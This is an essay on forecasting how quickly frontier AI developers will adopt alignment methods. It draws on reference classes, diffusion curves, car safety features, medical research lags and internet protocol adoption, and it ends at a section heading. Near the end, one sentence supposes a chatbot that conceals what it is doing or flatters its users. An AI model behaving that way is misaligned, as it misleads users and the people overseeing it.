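# Forecasting how fast alignment methods will be adopted from the history of safety technologies

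## The forecast and the ideas behind it

An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI system behave as its developers or users intend, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers. Forecasting the adoption of such a method means estimating how soon the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, will use it. The methods and the companies are both young, so they have little history of their own. One proposed approach is to measure how long older safety technologies, such as seat belts and railway brakes, took to pass from invention to general use, and to treat those intervals as a first estimate. An adoption lag is the time between a stated start event, such as first publication, and a stated end event, such as use in most new products.

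Suppose a research funder can pay for one of two methods, both aimed at AI systems that the funder expects in about five years. The first would remove nearly all of some danger but would force developers to rebuild their training process. The second would do half as much good but fits into their existing process. If the first has a 20 percent chance of being in use when those systems arrive and the second has a 60 percent chance, the second is the better bet, because its expected benefit is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the first method's full benefit, against 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for the first. A careful funder would also subtract whatever would have happened without the grant. These numbers are invented, but any funder in this position needs estimates like them. The quantity to forecast is $P(L < T)$, the probability that the adoption lag $L$ is shorter than the time $T$ left before the systems exist.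 Both $L$ and $T$ are uncertain.

### From publication to general use

An alignment method protects people only if developers use it, and even good technologies generally don't spread by themselves. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, list rigid institutions, missing infrastructure, habit and badly aligned incentives among the reasons why even a clearly superior technology may spread slowly. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, start from the premise that every alignment technique fails under some conditions, which is why safety researchers increasingly favor combining several. A funder may therefore need several methods to be in use at once.

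An alignment method goes from a paper to general use in several steps. Researchers publish the method, and others replicate the result, ideally on different models. A developer then tries it on one of its own models, at its real training scale, and looks for side effects. If the trial goes well, the developer ships the method in a product, which is the first deployment. The other frontier developers then have to adopt it too.

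The early steps take time partly because first versions tend to be bad. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, written for the research group AI Impacts, gives several examples. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a short message and failed for good after three weeks, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not produce enough to save the first patient. Korzekwa says this is an impression from a biased sample, and gives about a 50% chance that at least one of the essay's four patterns is mostly wrong. Still, it is a reason to expect that the method a developer eventually ships will differ a good deal from the one in the original paper, and that somebody will have to do the work of turning one into the other.

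Cost matters at the trial and at first deployment. The extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with an unaligned one, is called the alignment tax or safety tax. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with it, which are getting developers to accept the tax and doing research that lowers it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) takes the second approach. Its method adds synthetic text to a model's training data and needs no new algorithm or architecture. The paper predicts that developers will favor techniques that are simple to implement and reduce general capability only slightly.

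That rule of thumb is sensible, but it holds better for some developers than for others. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that shares the safety researcher's worries but is in a hurry. Such a company adopts the measures that reduce risk most relative to what it must give up. A company that acts to satisfy regulators, its own staff or the public will choose measures that satisfy them, and then it may matter more that outsiders can understand a measure and check that it is in place. How well a method works may therefore be a poor guide to whether developers will adopt it.

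The last step, from one developer to all of them, is not guaranteed. The economist Edwin Mansfield and co-workers studied 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. As Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, rivals had imitated 60 percent of the patented, successful ones within four years. Imitating a product took on average about 70 percent as long as developing it had, in some cases because the original firm had know-how that its patents did not disclose. Rivals stood to make money from these products, and AI developers have less reason to copy a safety method that only adds cost. But researchers often publish alignment methods openly, with no patent to work around. I would not use 60 percent as an estimate for AI, or as an upper or lower bound.

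Stopping the count at first deployment would also miss the developers who worry safety researchers most. The EA Forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) assumes that, without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies will adopt more outside safety standards than reckless ones. If so, the first company to adopt a method is likely to be the one that needed it least.

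### The outside view

One way to forecast adoption is to estimate the probability of each step in this chain and multiply them. If each of the four steps after publication has an 80 percent chance of success, given that the previous one succeeded, the chance that all four succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. People who consider the steps one at a time rarely expect the overall chance to be that low. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) made the same point about buildings in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the Pentagon's research agency. A building is finished on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or freak weather. Each of these is unlikely, but the chance that at least one will happen may be substantial.

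Kahneman and Tversky distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For the funder, singular information would be everything known about the method and its developers, and distributional information would be the record of earlier safety technologies. They argued that people rely on singular information and neglect distributional information even when they have it, and that this produces the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. They recommended asking "how long do such projects usually last?" before asking what might go wrong with the current one. Forecasters now call this approach the outside view, and the set of similar past cases the reference class.

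Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story of a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum. Its members guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months. Then someone asked the team's expert on curricula how earlier teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the result. Like the expert's answer, an adoption forecast needs to include both the share of methods that are never adopted and the range of times the others take.

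Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a three-step procedure: choose a class of similar past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. The first practical use came in October 2004, when the consultants Ove Arup reviewed the plans for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingency and optimism, which came to about £320 million. Based on cost overruns in earlier rail projects, Arup calculated that a budget with an even chance of being enough needed 40 percent on top of the base cost, or £357 million, and one with an 80 percent chance needed 57 percent, or £400 million. The method did not require Arup to predict what would go wrong on this particular line. The line was still at an early stage of planning, so the example shows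 how the correction works but not whether £400 million was right.

The tram's promoter could have argued for a smaller correction by showing strong evidence of better risk management. Kahneman and Tversky had a formula for how much weight such particulars deserve:

$$\text{corrected estimate} = \text{class average} + \rho \times (\text{intuitive estimate} - \text{class average})$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between past predictions of this kind and what actually happened. At $\rho = 0$ the forecaster should give the class average, and at $\rho = 1$ the forecaster should keep the intuitive estimate. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and $\rho$ is about 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 8,800. Suppose a funder feels that a method will be in general use in two years, when comparable technologies averaged twelve. With $\rho$ at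 0.3, the corrected estimate is nine years. But $\rho$ for alignment methods would itself be a guess, since measuring it requires a record of past predictions. Kahneman and Tversky also warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures.

### The S-shaped curve

So far adoption has looked like a single event with a date, but a technology usually spreads over years, and the date depends on how much spread one asks for. The standard description comes from corn. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a curve to the use of hybrid seed in different parts of the United States. Almost everywhere the share of land planted with it rose slowly, then fast, then slowly again, which gives a graph shaped like a stretched S. The usual formula is the logistic function:

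$$Y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(a + bt)}}$$

$Y(t)$ is the share of potential adopters who have adopted by time $t$, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The ceiling $K$ is the share the technology approaches in the long run. $b$ is the speed of adoption, and $a$ sets the curve's position in time. Adoption grows fastest at $t = -a/b$, when it has reached half its ceiling. In Griliches (1960), *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, a speed of 1.00 means a district took four years to go from 12 to 88 percent, and a speed of 0.5 means it took eight.

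Solving the formula for time gives the lag to any chosen level $y$:

$$t = \frac{1}{b}\left[\ln\frac{y}{K - y} - a\right]$$

The expression has no solution when $K$ is at or below $y$. For example, a technology with a ceiling of 40 percent never reaches majority adoption. Hybrid corn reached a low ceiling in some areas. By 1959, nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt was planted with hybrid seed, but adoption had leveled off at roughly 30 to 60 percent in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas because the seed was not profitable on poor, dry land.

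Profit explained much of the speed as well. Hybrids yielded some 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn nearly everywhere, so farmers on good land gained more bushels per acre and switched faster. Even so, almost no farmer planted only hybrid seed the first time. The South started late because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, more than a decade after the Corn Belt had its own. An alignment method that engineers must rework for each company's models could face a similar delay.

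The curve fits less well in other respects. It tracks the number of adopters but not how much each one uses the technology, so a developer that applies a method to one minor product would still count as an adopter. Fink and colleagues cite research in which national data stop following a logistic path once the measure includes intensity of use. There are also very few frontier developers. With six, the share of adopters can only change in steps of one sixth, which is too coarse to fit a smooth curve with much confidence. It is still useful to ask separately when adoption starts, how fast it goes and where it stops.

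### Two positions on the use of past lags

People who would start from past lags distrust forecasts by a method's inventors, who know it in detail and are deeply involved in it. Kahneman and Tversky warned that both conditions make the record of other cases look irrelevant. Flyvbjerg holds that the outside view helps most with kinds of projects that the planners have never attempted. The economist Robin Hanson, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, expects people to claim that the present case is an exception, as they did for the dot-com economy. Korzekwa takes a milder position, that AI probably won't follow the usual pattern of new technologies, but the pattern should still inform the starting estimate and help to show where AI departs from it. On this view, anyone who predicts two years where similar technologies took fifteen should be able to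 say which of the old delays has gone away.

Opponents argue that the outside view earned its reputation on cases that closely resemble one another, and that AI is not one of them. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, grants that a student who always plans to finish an essay ten days early and always finishes one day early will do so again, since each essay is much like the last. He argues that self-improving AI has no such set of similar past cases, and that people pick whichever reference class yields the answer they already hold. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* that a proper reference class needs a large sample and a tight resemblance, and that anything looser is only an analogy. Kahneman and Tversky themselves named the time a new product takes to reach the market as a quantity for which a reference class is hard to find. Seat belts needed factories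 and a new generation of cars, whereas a handful of companies could in principle add a training technique to their next models. Adoption lags have also been shrinking for two centuries. However, Yudkowsky was writing about forecasts of self-improvement, and a company deciding whether to pay for a safety measure is a much more familiar event. How familiar depends on the cases one compares it with, and any one method belongs to many reference classes.

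## Deciding when a lag starts and ends

A forecaster has to decide which events mark the start and end of a lag before choosing which past technologies to compare with an alignment method. This decision can change the forecast as much as the choice of technology does. For example, electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to keep a car from skidding, took 16, 22 or 39 years to spread in the United States, depending on which event counts as the end.

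### Two devices and their lags

The figures come from *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), a bulletin from the Highway Loss Data Institute, a nonprofit that gathers American car insurance data. Stability control first appeared on cars of model year 1995. The lag is 16 years if it ends in September 2011, when federal rules began requiring stability control on new light vehicles. It is 22 years if it ends with model year 2017, when stability control had become standard on every new series (a series is one line of cars, such as the Honda Accord). It is 39 years if it ends in 2034, when the institute predicts that 95 percent of registered vehicles will have stability control.

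Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent, arrived in model year 2006. The best count of new vehicles is in *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) by PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between nine carmakers and the federal road safety agency. Of the vehicles these carmakers built for model year 2015, 4 percent had automatic braking. The share rose to 39 percent for 2018, 56 percent for 2019 and 94 percent for 2023, so the device took 13 years to reach half of new vehicles. The institute expects 51 percent of registered vehicles to have it in 2028 and 95 percent by 2045. According to the National Safety Council, the institute's 2025 update forecasts 55 percent of registered vehicles in 2029, which fits the earlier forecast.

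| End event | Stability control, from 1995 | Automatic braking, from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of new vehicles | 10 to 15 years (2005–2010) | 13 years (2019) |
| Legal requirement | 16 years (2011) | 23 years (2029, scheduled) |
| Half of registered vehicles | about 20 years (2015) | 22 years (2028, forecast) |
| Standard on every new series | 22 years (2017) | not yet in model year 2023 |
| 95 percent of registered vehicles | 39 years (2034, forecast) | 39 years (2045, forecast) |

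Two of the entries for stability control are approximate. It was standard on 23 percent of new vehicle series in 2004 and 91 percent in 2010, so it passed half between those years. According to the institute's 2015 edition, 47 percent of registered vehicles had it in 2014, so it probably reached half in 2015. The 2029 date for automatic braking could also change. The car-industry site AI Online reported that campaigners were urging the regulator in 2026 to keep the rule.

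The lags for the two devices differ by at most seven years when measured to the same end event, but the lag for automatic braking triples between the first row of the table and the last.

Stability control took 16 years to go from the first car to the legal deadline for new ones. Automatic braking took 16 years to go from the first car to September 2022, the date by which twenty carmakers had promised to fit it to nearly all their new vehicles. In both cases the institute expects another 23 years to pass before 95 percent of the cars on the road have the device, which makes each lag 39 years. The institute's 2012 edition made a similar calculation for forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to a likely crash. Even if every new car had carried the device from model year 2013, it would not have reached 95 percent of registered vehicles until 2034, 21 years later. More than half of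 each 39-year lag is therefore the time people take to replace their cars, which carmakers could not have shortened much by deciding faster.

The length of a lag also depends on what is counted. In model year 2015, carmakers offered automatic braking, as standard or as an option, on 39 percent of series, but PARTS counted it on 4 percent of vehicles. The gap exists partly because PARTS does not include makers such as Mercedes and BMW, and partly because many buyers did not pay for the option. The 2012 edition warned that counting series can be deceptive, since new safety features usually start on luxury cars, which sell in small numbers. In 2023, automatic braking was available on 36 percent of registered vehicles but installed on only about 28 percent. The institute finds that a feature reaches half the fleet one to five years later if one counts installed devices rather than available ones.

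### How the institute makes its forecasts

The institute records whether each feature was standard, optional or unavailable for every combination of model year, make and series, and matches this to registration counts. It estimates how many buyers chose the optional features from data that 13 manufacturers supplied. Then it constructs a future fleet. New registrations grow by 0.7 percent a year, the average of the past 30 years, and cars disappear at the rate at which cars of the same age disappeared in the past, with a small adjustment because cars are lasting longer. Finally, it fits a curve to the share of vehicles that have the feature. Written as a formula, the forecast for calendar year $t$ is roughly

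$$F(t) = \frac{\sum_m N(m,t)\,p(m,t)}{\sum_m N(m,t)}, \qquad p(m,t) = \Phi(\alpha + \beta t + \gamma m)$$

$N(m,t)$ is the number of vehicles of model year $m$ still registered in year $t$, and $p(m,t)$ is the share of them that have the feature. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. The institute estimates $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from past data. It also accounts for any law or industry promise that covers new vehicles. For stability control, the 2012 edition set the share at 100 percent for model years after the requirement.

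One weakness is that $\Phi$ always approaches 100 percent, so the model fixes in advance the ceiling that Griliches estimated separately for each corn district. Curve-adaptive headlights, which swivel as the car turns, were standard on a smaller share of new series in 2020 than in 2015, possibly because carmakers found that ordinary LED headlights could earn top safety ratings. The model still predicts that they will reach 95 percent of the fleet sometime after 2050, though the institute doubts that they ever will.

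The forecasts have a mixed record. The institute's 2017 edition forecast that about 5 percent of registered vehicles would have automatic braking in 2021, but its 2022 edition estimated the actual figure at 18 percent. *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer*, from the institute's sister organization IIHS, came closer, forecasting 24 percent for 2023 when a later estimate was 28 percent. Yet the 2017, 2022 and 2024 editions all forecast that automatic braking would reach 95 percent in 2045, probably because that date depends mostly on the industry's 2022 promise and on how long old cars last. For stability control, the 95 percent date moved from 2029 in the 2012 edition to 2032, then 2035, then 2034. The 2012 edition assumed that cars would leave the road as fast as they had in the past, but the average age of American passenger vehicles has risen by about a tenth in the last ten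 years, to 12.8 years.

The 39-year lags are predictions, since neither 95 percent date has arrived. In the registration data, stability control's share was 80 percent in 2023, so its lag to 95 percent is longer than 28 years. Statisticians call such a lag right-censored, meaning that observation ended before adoption reached 95 percent and only a minimum lag is known.

### Which events serve which decisions

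All the lags so far start at first deployment. This suits an insurer, because claims don't change before the device is on sale, but it leaves out the laboratory work. Someone deciding whether to fund basic research would want to start from the idea, though ideas are hard to date. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, concluded that the choice of starting point is always somewhat arbitrary and greatly affects the total. Their case study of the antipsychotic drug olanzapine covers 28 years from the early research to a British recommendation, but only 20 from the drug's "discovery" to its widespread use.

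A patent has an exact date and is the natural start for a company that wants to know how much of its patent protection will be left when sales begin. Hanney and colleagues cite average times from patent to launch of 8.5 years for drugs against infections and 15 years for drugs that act on the immune system. A working demonstration is a better start for a funder deciding whether to pay for development, because it shows that the technology can work.

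Public health officials may prefer to start from published evidence of benefit, so that the lag measures how long people went without protection that was known to work. But some devices spread without such evidence. Early research on antilock brakes found no safety benefit, and regulators never required them, yet by 2010 they were available on 88 percent of registered vehicles. Their first deployment is also open to dispute, because they appeared on the 1971 Chrysler Imperial but modern versions have been on sale continuously only since model year 1985. The 2012 edition predicted that they would reach 95 percent of registered vehicles in 2015, which is a lag of 44 years from 1971 or 30 years from 1985.

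For an inventor or an investor, the useful end event is first deployment, which shows whether anyone will put the device in a real product. A parts supplier planning a factory needs the date when half of new products will have it. Insurers and hospitals need to know about the installed base, meaning all the units in service, because crashes involve old cars as well as new ones.

The date of a legal requirement is a poor measure of how quickly a technology spread, though it matters to companies that have to comply and campaigners planning a budget. Stability control was already standard on 91 percent of new series in model year 2010, before the requirement covered all light vehicles. Automatic braking was on 94 percent of new PARTS vehicles six years before its scheduled deadline. In both cases, the legal date reflects the pace of rulemaking more than the time carmakers took to adopt the technology.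 The prospect of a law may still have sped up adoption, which matters when choosing comparable cases.

### The 17 years in medicine

Medicine has a well-known adoption lag, and it shows what happens when people average lags with different definitions. Health researchers often say that new evidence takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that few were comparable. Three sources had arrived at 17 years, but they had measured different things:

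- Balas and Boren went from original research to implementation.
- Jonathan Grant, one of the review's authors, had worked with colleagues back through four generations of cited papers on the care of newborns. Individual advances took between 13 and 21 years.
- Wratschko went from the discovery of a drug to its sale, and 17 years was the top of the range.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the agreement may be partly an artifact. Citation indexes, other records and people's memories don't go back far enough to capture the longest lags, so estimates may cluster below a common limit.

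Balas and Boren got their figure of 17 years by adding up phases from separate studies. Average durations add up to the average for the whole process only if they describe the same cases and each phase begins when the previous one ends. One of their phases came from a study that gave a range of 6 to 13 years. Morris and colleagues calculate that allowing for this range makes the total anywhere from 17 to 23 years. Phases can also overlap. Hanney and colleagues describe a British study of screening for aneurysms, dangerous swellings of the main artery in the abdomen. It began in 1984 and reported in 1991, but the next stage of research had already started in 1989. They therefore counted five years for that phase instead of the full seven.

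These differences affect estimates of the return on research spending. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that British research on heart disease earned 9 percent a year in health gains, assuming a lag of 17 years. The estimate would be 13 percent with a lag of 10 years and 6 percent with a lag of 25.

People still use the 17-year figure despite the review. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, a 2020 article, says the idea of an average 17-year lag has gained considerable traction since the review came out, and attributes the figure to Morris and colleagues. A forecaster could average 17 years from medicine, 16 from the law on stability control and 39 from the fleet forecast for automatic braking to get 24 years, but that average would not measure any actual lag.

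### Translating the events to AI

For an alignment method, the first usable date is normally publication, because researchers rarely patent these methods and often post a paper within months of getting a result. Most methods build on earlier versions, though, so a forecaster can date a method from the paper that first proposed the general idea, the one that first tested it on a language model, or the one that made it cheap enough to use. Picking the last makes the lag look short and relies on hindsight, since nobody knows when a paper comes out whether its version will catch on.

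Sometimes a company uses a method before publishing anything about it, which makes the lag zero or negative. Such cases belong in a history of alignment methods, but not in the sample for a funder whose method is already public and still unused, because that method's lag is already positive.

The first released model that uses the method corresponds to the first car with stability control. Its release shows that the method works at full scale and that at least one company found the cost acceptable. But it is a weak measure of protection because, as noted earlier, the first company to adopt the method may be the one that needed it least.

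Use by three leading developers is the closest equivalent to use in half of new products. If there are six frontier developers, three is half of them, one short of a majority. But if those three serve most users, most new AI use would involve the method. As with cars, the level of adoption depends on whether one counts companies, models or the amount of use.

For someone who thinks that a single unprotected system could cause a catastrophe, the right end event is use by all frontier developers. The date of that event depends entirely on the slowest company, which may never adopt the method. The list of frontier developers also keeps changing, so even after all of them use the method, a newcomer can join the list without using it.

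The car figures transfer worst to the installed base. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can move its customers to a new model and retire the old one, so replacement could take months rather than the decades it takes with cars. Copies of downloadable models, however, can stay in use for as long as anyone wants to run them. The developer can't recall them, and users can weaken their safety measures through further training. There is also no register of downloaded models from which to calculate a share, as the institute does with cars. This event matters most to someone worried about misuse of old models, but they will have to estimate it roughly from figures such as download counts.

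### One start and one end

Hanney and colleagues faced a similar choice in medicine. They began with nearly 200 possible milestones and cut them to 11, looking for ones that had a clear date, mattered for understanding the delay, and could be found in generally available information. By those standards, the best pair for general use is the following:

- **Start:** the first public paper or post that describes the method and reports a test of it on a trained model.
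- **End:** the first day on which each of three leading developers has released a main model that uses the method by default.

Anyone can look up the start date, and it falls around when a funder must decide whether to support further work. Measuring from first deployment would leave out the period when the funder's money could make a difference, and measuring from proof of benefit would lead to arguments about what counts as proof.

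The end event doesn't depend on the most eager company or the most reluctant one. It covers only new products, so it leaves out the decades it takes to replace older cars, a delay that has no equivalent for models running on a developer's servers. "By default" excludes safety features that customers have to switch on, for the same reason that the institute distinguishes available features from installed ones. "Leading" needs a rule, such as the top three companies in a named public capability ranking on the day in question.

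Suppose researchers publish a method in March 2027. One leading developer releases a main model with it in January 2028, a second follows in September 2028 and a third in February 2030, while three other frontier developers never adopt it. The lag is 10 months to first deployment and 35 months to the recommended end event, while the lag to adoption by all frontier developers has no end. A forecaster should record all three, since the dates take little extra work to collect and a funder who worries about the slowest companies will want to know about adoption by all developers.

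Companies don't always disclose how they train their models, so the recorded date may be the date of an announcement, and the true lag may be shorter. A company may also apply a weak version of a method and still claim to use it. PARTS has the same problem with cars, because manufacturers decided for themselves which vehicles met its definitions, and nobody tested how well the brakes worked.

The older cases also need new dates before anyone can compare them with AI. Automatic braking took 13 years from its first sale to reach half of new vehicles. Counting from the first published test would add the years the device spent in development to the lag.

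## Choosing comparable cases

Suppose researchers publish a training method that makes a chatbot less likely to mislead its users. A forecaster could class it with safety devices, software updates, machine-learning techniques, or expenses that mostly benefit people outside the company. All four descriptions are accurate, but each points to a different record of how long adoption took. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes with different base rates (the share of past cases that turned out a given way), and nothing about the event settles which class to use.

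### The reference class problem

Suppose 70 percent of software updates come into general use within five years, but only 15 percent of safety measures that mainly protect outsiders do. The chatbot method belongs to both classes. Averaging the two figures would be arbitrary, because the rate among cases in both classes could be higher than 70 percent, lower than 15, or anywhere in between. The forecaster would have to look at those cases themselves, and there may be only three or four.

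The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A life insurer can narrow the class from adults to fifty-year-old smokers and still have thousands of deaths to count. With adoption lags, even a little narrowing leaves too few cases for reliable statistics. Reichenbach defined probability as a frequency, but Alan Hájek's 2007 paper *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* argues that people who treat probability as a degree of belief also face the problem of choosing a class. Hájek proposed treating conditional probabilities as the basic kind. For a forecaster, this means stating the class with every probability, as in "a 40 percent chance of adoption within five years for a software measure that the developer pays for".

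*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. A car insurer can test which ways of grouping drivers best predict next year's claims, but a funder assessing one method has no set of predictions to test. *Multitudinous outside views* says that if the choice of class is subjective, it starts to look like "inside-views all the way down", where an inside view is a forecast from the details of the case. I think that is too pessimistic, because two people can usually agree on whether railways had to refit old wagons, even if they disagree about how long AI companies will take to act.

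### Picking the class that suits

When people argue about such forecasts, each side often keeps returning to its own preferred class, which *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, from the forum LessWrong, calls "reference class tennis". It suggests that this happens because intuitions come partly from remembered cases, so people who try to explain an intuition point to whatever looks similar. In a dispute about alignment methods, an optimist might mention an encryption upgrade that a few web companies switched on for everybody, and a pessimist might mention seat belts.

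Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspect that people generally stop looking for analogies once they find one that supports their forecast. In their example, the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, after comparing the site only with Milford Haven in Wales, which officials considered the most similar port. Two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

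Yudkowsky argues that a loose class is only an analogy, and his test is that the new case must not differ from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. The car record fails this test, and most other classes that a forecaster could use for alignment methods probably fail it too, so there is good reason to give wide ranges.

People who agree on an analogy can still use it for different purposes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Some are about the early development of a powerful technology, and others are about international security, international institutions or domestic safety rules. They also draw on different parts of nuclear history. Several examine the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945. Others look at the failed postwar plan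 for international control, Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, or the regulation of nuclear power.

People have drawn different lessons even from the same period of nuclear history. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success, though they probably helped cause later censorship. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the bomb project that important AI ideas would leak even under wartime security. "Nuclear technology" is therefore far too vague to serve as a reference class, and because it is a single history, it can't supply a distribution of outcomes.

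Hatz defends the analogy because it provides concepts such as deterrence, warns against approaches that failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. These uses don't require close similarity, and sometimes the lesson comes from how the two technologies differ. Estimating a lag does require close similarity, because the forecaster applies the old case's number to the new one. Nuclear history can still suggest features to look for. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. An alignment method that rivals can copy only by seeing how the first company trains its models would probably spread slowly for the same reason.

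### Setting the rules before looking up the dates

Green and Armstrong's remedy is to have experts assess similar cases and an administrator derive the forecast. The experts list as many similar cases as they can, describe how each resembles and differs from the new case, rate its similarity, and match its outcome to one of the new case's possible outcomes. The administrator then applies a rule, such as choosing the outcome matched to the highest-rated case.

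A test of structured analogies used eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover and a dispute between two countries over a dam, each with three to six possible outcomes. Experts using unaided judgment chose the right outcome 32 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for guessing. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time, and 60 percent of the time when the experts thought of at least two cases on their own and had direct experience with the closest one. Discussing the problem with colleagues did not help.

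This is encouraging, but the researchers did not assign experts to methods at random, and the experts chose from a list of outcomes, which is easier than estimating a duration. An older experiment that Green and Armstrong describe is closer to this problem. Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 123 people how long they would need for a computer assignment. Those who first recalled similar tasks were less optimistic, especially if they described how those tasks related to the assignment, and twice the proportion of them finished within their own estimates.

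Before looking up any dates, the forecaster should write down the events that start and end an adoption lag, the features to match and the scoring rule. People who know the technologies then nominate cases, including inventions that never caught on, and score them. Someone else collects the dates. If the forecaster changes the rules afterwards, the forecast should include the results under both sets of rules.

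The forecaster should also use more than one reference class. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman said that the right class for the Israeli curriculum project was obvious, but that a film could be compared with the director's other films or with films of the same genre. He advised looking at the statistics for several classes and thinking harder if they disagree, and he thought Flyvbjerg would advise the same.

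Disagreement between classes matters most when it changes the decision. The funder in the earlier example is choosing between a powerful method with a 20 percent chance of being in use in time and one that would do half as much good. The second is the better choice if its own chance is above 40 percent. If one class puts that chance at 60 percent and another at 30, the average of 45 percent favors the second method but hides that the choice depends on which class is right. The funder should see both numbers and then find out which differences between the classes produce the gap.

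### Features that affect speed

A feature is useful for choosing comparable cases if it changes how fast a technology spreads, and there is evidence for several such features. One is the number of organizations that must agree to adopt the technology. Version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, was finished in August 2018. *The Era of TLS 1.3* (Holz, Amann and colleagues, 2019) checked more than 275 million internet domains the following May and found more support than any earlier version had gained so early. The paper attributes this to a very small number of companies. Cloudflare, which handles incoming traffic for other firms' websites, could enable the new version for its customers, and most of the connections that used it went to Facebook and Google. Companies like Facebook and Google also make the browser or app at the other end of the connection, so they can adopt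 a new version without waiting for other organizations.

The new version also made connections faster, which gave the companies a commercial reason to adopt it, so the small number of adopters doesn't fully explain its uptake. Even a few large companies don't always adopt a technology at the same time. Akamai, another big provider, had announced support for mid-2018, but as far as Holz and colleagues knew, it still hadn't enabled the new version a year later.

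Who pays and who benefits matters too. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, model a user who adopts a security technology only when the benefit exceeds the cost. The benefit grows as others adopt. In the version they use, when a fraction $x$ of users has adopted, each adopter gains

$$B(x) = \ln(1 + Qx), \qquad Q = e^{M} - 1$$

where $M$ is the gain once everyone has adopted. If adoption costs each user $c$, nobody gains by adopting until the fraction passes a tipping point, which comes from setting $B(x) = c$:

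$$x^* = \frac{e^{c} - 1}{e^{M} - 1}$$

With $M = 3$ and $c = 1.8$, in arbitrary units, the tipping point is 26 percent. Halving the cost lowers it to 8 percent. Among six developers, this would let the first adopter act alone instead of needing a second to join. Ozment and Schechter also discuss ways to get past the tipping point, such as subsidies, agreements to adopt together, and bundling the technology with something users already want.

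DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to the internet's address system, illustrates the problem. *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment* (Lian, Rescorla and colleagues, 2013) explains that a website that deploys DNSSEC protects the visitors whose software checks the signatures. Visitors with faulty, incompatible software can no longer reach the site, so its owner loses traffic in order to protect some of the visitors.

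Unlike a protocol, an alignment method works on a developer's own model whether or not rivals use it. But a company that alone accepts a slower or less capable model may lose customers. A method that also makes the model more useful avoids this problem, so it belongs in a different class from one that only protects third parties.

A safety technology spreads more slowly when someone has to replace or refit old units. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute, carmakers offered rear cameras on 88 percent of new vehicle series in model year 2014, but only 24 percent of registered vehicles were models that offered one. Cloudflare did not face this delay when it enabled TLS 1.3, and an AI developer that can retire the old model on its servers does not face it either.

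Visible failures can bring a very fast response. *Regulatory lags for New Technology* (2013), a collection of notes by the writer Gwern, includes the case of high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. It became possible in 1998 and grew rapidly from 2005. On May 6, 2010, American share prices briefly collapsed in the "flash crash", and the market regulator published new rules for halting trading on June 10. Gwern thought these early rules did little about the underlying problem. People remember the disasters that led to reform better than the ones that didn't, so a list of famous accidents will exaggerate how often accidents lead to reform. In AI, a chatbot that conceals what it is doing may give nobody a reason to act, unlike one that visibly flatters its users.

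### What a mandate changes, and how long it takes to arrive

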